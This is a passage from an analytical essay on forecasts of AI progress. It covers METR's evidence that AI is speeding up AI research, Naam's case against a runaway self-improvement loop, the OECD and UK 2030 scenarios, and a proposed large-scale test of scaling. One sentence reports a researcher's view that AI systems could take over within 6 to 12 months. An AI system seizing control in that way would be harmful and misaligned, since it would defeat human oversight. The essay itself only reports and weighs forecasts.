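| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |

Starting more projects at once doesn't help if the computers are already busy, because the projects have to share them. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help more. If the researcher in the example could reach the same conclusion with half as many experiments, the project would take 3.5 weeks, nearly three times as fast as originally. So METR's finding that models were only just acceptable at designing evaluations matters more here than how much code they write.

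According to OpenAI figures reported in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship was constant, each doubling of token use came with about 7% more experiments. The extra tokens may also have made the experiments better, which a count of experiments wouldn't show.

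### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Many people in the industry expect a feedback loop in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last. Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, expects very rapid progress but doubts that it will run away. He argues that each step of the loop has diminishing returns: more tokens produce few extra experiments, further progress needs ever more compute, and good ideas get harder to find. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

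A simple model shows what such a weak loop would do. Suppose that new computers and staff improve AI by one unit. The better AI helps researchers to improve it by a further k units, which leads to another k² units, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k).

If k is 1 or more, the loop can keep producing improvements indefinitely without new computers or staff. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to do this has a k of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI's help would add only 11% to 25% to the gains from other sources.

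METR's later estimate for Anthropic implies a stronger effect. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, without AI it would have risen only to 1.2 times the old pace. AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2, a gain of 67%, which corresponds to a k of 0.4. That is at least twice the highest k consistent with Naam's estimate, but still too low for the loop to sustain itself.

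Both estimates could be roughly right if much of the gain came from a one-off change. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding over to agents in little more than a year, and a company can only do that once. The pace would then stay high without continuing to rise. Soon after the release of Claude Mythos, Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress more broadly was speeding up. METR has since supplied much better evidence of an acceleration, but its data cover only about a year, too short a period to show whether the acceleration will compound.

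Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation from a doubling in the pace of progress would give superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic is roughly as follows. Suppose it took a year of progress to double the pace, and the same amount of progress doubles it again. At the new pace, the second doubling takes six months, the third takes three months and the fourth takes six weeks, so all the doublings after the first fit into a single year. If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year. If it requires four times as much, the later doublings take two years, then four, then eight. Naam and Cotra therefore both need to know how quickly the returns diminish.

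*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best available reply to Naam, but Anthropic redacted evidence that included details of the bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. Critics of the bottleneck argument add that highly capable systems may find ways around constraints that hold people up. For instance, an AI that could predict the result of an experiment from a much smaller one would need far less compute.

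Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed its early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

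Running more copies of a model may not supply the missing idea either. Naam argues that adding agents mostly solves problems faster, and that the gain in their ability to solve harder problems soon levels off. If each of a million independent copies has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one will find it, but even a billion copies won't help if the model can't find the idea at all. The introduction to Naam's article mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit that solution to a large swarm of agents. Naam leaves open whether groups of agents can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement may require.

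### How long a new idea might take

In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disputes the common assumption that AGI must be decades away if it needs a new paradigm. He argues that companies will not put their full effort into finding one while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they could all turn to the search at once, with far more researchers and computers than any earlier generation had.

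The history of continual learning is a reason for caution, because researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and still have no general cure. But for most of that time few people worked on the problem, and their networks were tiny. The amount of unused effort may also be smaller than Alexander's argument suggests, since Hassabis says half of Google DeepMind's effort already goes to work other than scaling. Alexander's argument still shows that the need for a new idea is little help in predicting the date without an estimate of how hard people and AI systems will look for it.

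In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mostly because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's findings bear directly on this assumption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a twofold speed-up puts actual progress several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project published another update in November 2026 in response to METR's report.

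Other forecasters have also changed their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause. Dwarkesh Patel, who has long argued that today's models lack an essential ability, now expects superintelligence by 2030, close to the scaling optimists' forecasts.

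## The OECD's four scenarios and why none was ruled out

Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is at one end of a range that government advisers have considered. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a paper by Hobbs and colleagues that sets out four scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slowest, AI is hardly better than it was in 2025, and in the fastest it matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios".

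### How the OECD built its scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed published research, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eight of the nine worked at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute, so none came from the companies that train the largest models. The paper covers evidence up to October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. Theirs is a working paper, so it doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

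| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Software tasks it finishes half the time | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025, with detailed prompts and checking by people | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Does well-defined jobs, but learns little after release | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does long professional tasks on a computer and learns on the job to some extent | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
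| Progress accelerates | Does almost all professional computer work and keeps learning | Over 1 month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

For science questions, the paper doubles a measured 741 minutes and gives the result as one day, so each day in the table means 24 hours. METR's measure, which the paper extrapolates, counts hours of work, so two days is a little over a full-time working week and 24 days is more than three months of full-time work.

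All four software figures start from a task length of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If progress continues, the doubling time stays the same. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. If progress stalls, the task length doubles once more and then stays flat.

### What each position would expect

Scaling optimists would expect progress to accelerate, or at least continue, while architectural sceptics would expect it to stall or slow. The paper's main explanation for a stall is that existing methods reach fundamental limits and no advance as important as the transformer follows. This is close to the sceptics' view, although LeCun hopes to develop a replacement for those methods himself.

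"Forgetful AI", a variant of "Progress continues", best matches the breakthrough realists' view. In it, models get much better at creative work and at monitoring their own reasoning, but larger contexts, databases and regular retraining fail to give them flexible continual learning. If someone found the missing idea in time, realists would expect acceleration too.

The outcome in 2030 may not show which of the three positions was right, because the scenarios describe how far AI gets and not why. Progress could stall because investors lost patience or governments intervened, and neither would be evidence about transformers. The paper's acceleration scenario combines more scaling, new breakthroughs and help from AI in research, so all three camps could claim to have been partly right.

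### Why the record up to 2025 fitted all four

**The same trend leads to very different futures.** With a start in late 2025, which reproduces the paper's figures for mid-2030, its rules give these task lengths in hours of work:

| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 4.6 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| After two years | 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 36 |
| Mid-2030 | 4.6 | 58 | 585 | over 730 |

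After a year, the three scenarios with growth differ by only about 15%. METR's measurements are far less precise than that. Its range for GPT-5 was 2 to 8 hours, which would cover all four scenarios. But by 2030, "Progress continues" is ten times as high as "Progress slows".

Small changes to the rules also move the dates by years. Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30% less time, their fastest scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

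The compute used for leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew several-fold a year. Suppose a test score rose ten points a year over the same period. More compute might account for all ten points, five or none, because the two grew together. If a power shortage then stopped compute from growing, the score might stop rising, rise at half the pace or rise as before.

One study cited in the paper attributes 60% to 95% of the gains in prediction to scale, but that range is wide and the study covers only the years before reasoning models. Some analysts also argue that the most important new methods bring little benefit in small models but large gains in big ones, so less compute would also slow progress in methods, though others dispute this. Even with inside access at Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

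**Researchers replace tests once models solve them.** HellaSwag, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, was designed, like ARC-AGI, to target weaknesses in existing models. An algorithm chose the wrong answers most likely to mislead those models. Scores on such a test start low, climb, and flatten near 100% because they can't go much higher. A series of these climbs looks much the same whether general ability is growing steadily or developers are closing one narrow gap after another.

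**Success on checkable tasks may not spread.** Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from reasoning training seem to carry over to other work less well than gains from pretraining. In 2025, the measured length of tasks AI could complete ranged from 741 minutes for science questions to under two minutes for operating a computer or a simulated robot arm. Self-driving software could drive for 93 minutes without help, and that figure doubled only every 20 months. Progress may accelerate if the rapid improvement in mathematics spreads to other kinds of work. Otherwise, the result may be what the paper calls "AI as a Narrow Tool", with excellent theorem provers and coding aids that cannot manage a project.

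### Possible does not mean equally likely

The four scenarios can all remain possible without being equally likely. Hobbs and colleagues set no threshold for dropping a scenario, and even someone who gives a stall a 5% chance can't rule it out. Their experts expected AI's abilities in 2030 to fall between "Progress slows" and "Progress continues". Some also found superintelligence plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades.

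The paper gives good reasons to doubt its own scenario of stalled progress. New algorithms will probably keep appearing, and scaling and reasoning training should bring some improvement even if their returns are disappointing.

Planners can manage to some extent without the missing probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and damaging events without first agreeing on the odds. But the scaling debate is largely about what is likely, so a list of possibilities does little to advance it.

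### What 2026 changed

The stalled scenario was out of date when the paper appeared. It has AI finishing four-hour software tasks in 2030, but METR had already measured 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to Cotra, the long-run trend had implied tasks of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

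Under the OECD's rules, AI would be able to complete 40-hour tasks in spring 2028 if progress continued, and in the second half of 2027 even if it accelerated. Part of the difference comes from the paper's low starting point of 137 minutes, although its text gives 217 minutes for GPT-5. But even from 217 minutes, the accelerating scenario would reach only about 12 hours after a year.

Sarma and colleagues made a better forecast from the same kind of data. Early in 2026 they wrote that agents could do week-long pieces of work by the late 2020s on the long-run trend, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration lasted, which it did. At METR's latest rate, the best models would pass the OECD's 24-day figure around the end of 2027, or about a year later at the old seven-month rate.

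Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could progress rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. If AI stopped improving today, it would still be able to finish 40-hour software tasks in 2030, not far short of the 58 hours in "Progress slows". The stalled scenario also has AI managing only some university-level mathematics. AI can already do more than that, so this could describe 2030 only if people lost existing technology. The scenario's account of robots and continual learning remains much more plausible.

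The slower scenarios also look more realistic when measured by work inside companies. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents had a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, below even the figure for the stalled scenario. This comparison is unfair to the OECD, which extrapolated test results. Still, Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario gives horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's at 80% success. Progress on METR's tests in 2026 was faster than in any of the OECD's scenarios, but agents' reliability at work was far below what the boldest forecasters had expected.

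Overall, the year made the two faster scenarios more likely than they seemed in October 2025, at least for software and mathematics.

### The British scenarios and the International AI Safety Report

The UK's Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, could use evidence from the first months of 2026, including METR's 12-hour measurement. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out on 15 June, has no stalled scenario. It groups five scenarios under three rates of progress:

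| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

Scenarios in the same row differ in other ways, such as how widely people use AI and how many jobs it displaces. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, limited adoption brings little economic growth, while in Open Frontier many more organisations use AI and it displaces far more workers.

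GO-Science expects AI to keep improving in every scenario. Even after a sharp slowdown, it thinks companies could gain from finding new ways to build AI into products. In its middle scenario, AI comes close to AGI, whereas in the OECD's "Progress continues" scenario, AI still has serious weaknesses in continual learning. The British scenario describes much more capable AI, which the headings alone don't show.

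GO-Science doesn't estimate likelihoods either. If every scenario were equally likely, take-off would have a 20% chance in the British set and acceleration a 25% chance in the OECD's. A slowdown or stall would have a 40% chance in the British set and 50% in the OECD's. These differences would arise only because the British set has five scenarios and the OECD's has four.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Bengio, also treats a plateau, steady progress and rapid acceleration as plausible by 2030. But this only weakly confirms the OECD paper's view, because the two documents are not independent. The OECD says its scenarios contributed to the safety report, Bengio was one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper, and Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for its input.

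### RAND's $10 billion test

Sarma and colleagues would narrow the range by testing models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more. They would check whether the models perform robustly on unfamiliar reasoning, long, multi-step problems, and questions of cause and effect, such as whether a drug helped when the patients who took it were healthier to begin with.

A $10 billion training run would be far larger than the runs behind most of the Claude models of 2026, which each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In 2025, an NVIDIA H100 chip cost roughly $2 an hour and did roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a dollar bought about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, and a $10 billion run would be some 70 times larger. No company seems to have announced one. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶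 operations in a run, companies may not need one soon.

If someone did carry out the test, these would be the most natural readings:

| Result | Position it supports |
|---|---|
| Robust on all three kinds of problem, with today's methods | Scaling optimists |
| Robust, but only after a new kind of training | Optimists or realists, depending on how new the training is |
| Robust on some kinds and persistently weak on others | Breakthrough realists |
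| Brittle on everything unfamiliar | Architectural sceptics |

One transformer that handled all three kinds of problem would refute the claim that no transformer can. A disappointing model would be weaker evidence, because its developer might just have made poor choices.

The test also leaves out learning on the job, so a model could pass every part without giving realists a reason to change their minds. To persuade them, the test would need to include a trial lasting several months.

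Cost is a poor measure of scale because a company that spends $10 billion will also use its newest methods. To isolate the effect of scale, it could train models by one fixed method at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, and test all three on the same unfamiliar problems. The two smaller runs would add only 11% to the cost of the largest. The results would be strong evidence for scaling if performance improved steadily with size, or that the method lacked something if performance stayed flat.

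Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that would not require such a large run. They think planners should reconsider long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. At METR's latest rate, AI would be able to complete three-week tasks in the first half of 2027. Reaching that point would be good evidence about how soon AGI might arrive, but it would not show whether compute or new methods had brought AGI closer.

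The hardest part is making sure the problems are unfamiliar to the model. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions that change every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and problem sets under strict access controls. These measures stop a model from memorising the answers, but it may still have been trained on thousands of similar problems, as GPT-6 Astra may have been before it played ARC-AGI-3. To rule that out, independent testers would need to see what the company trained the model on.
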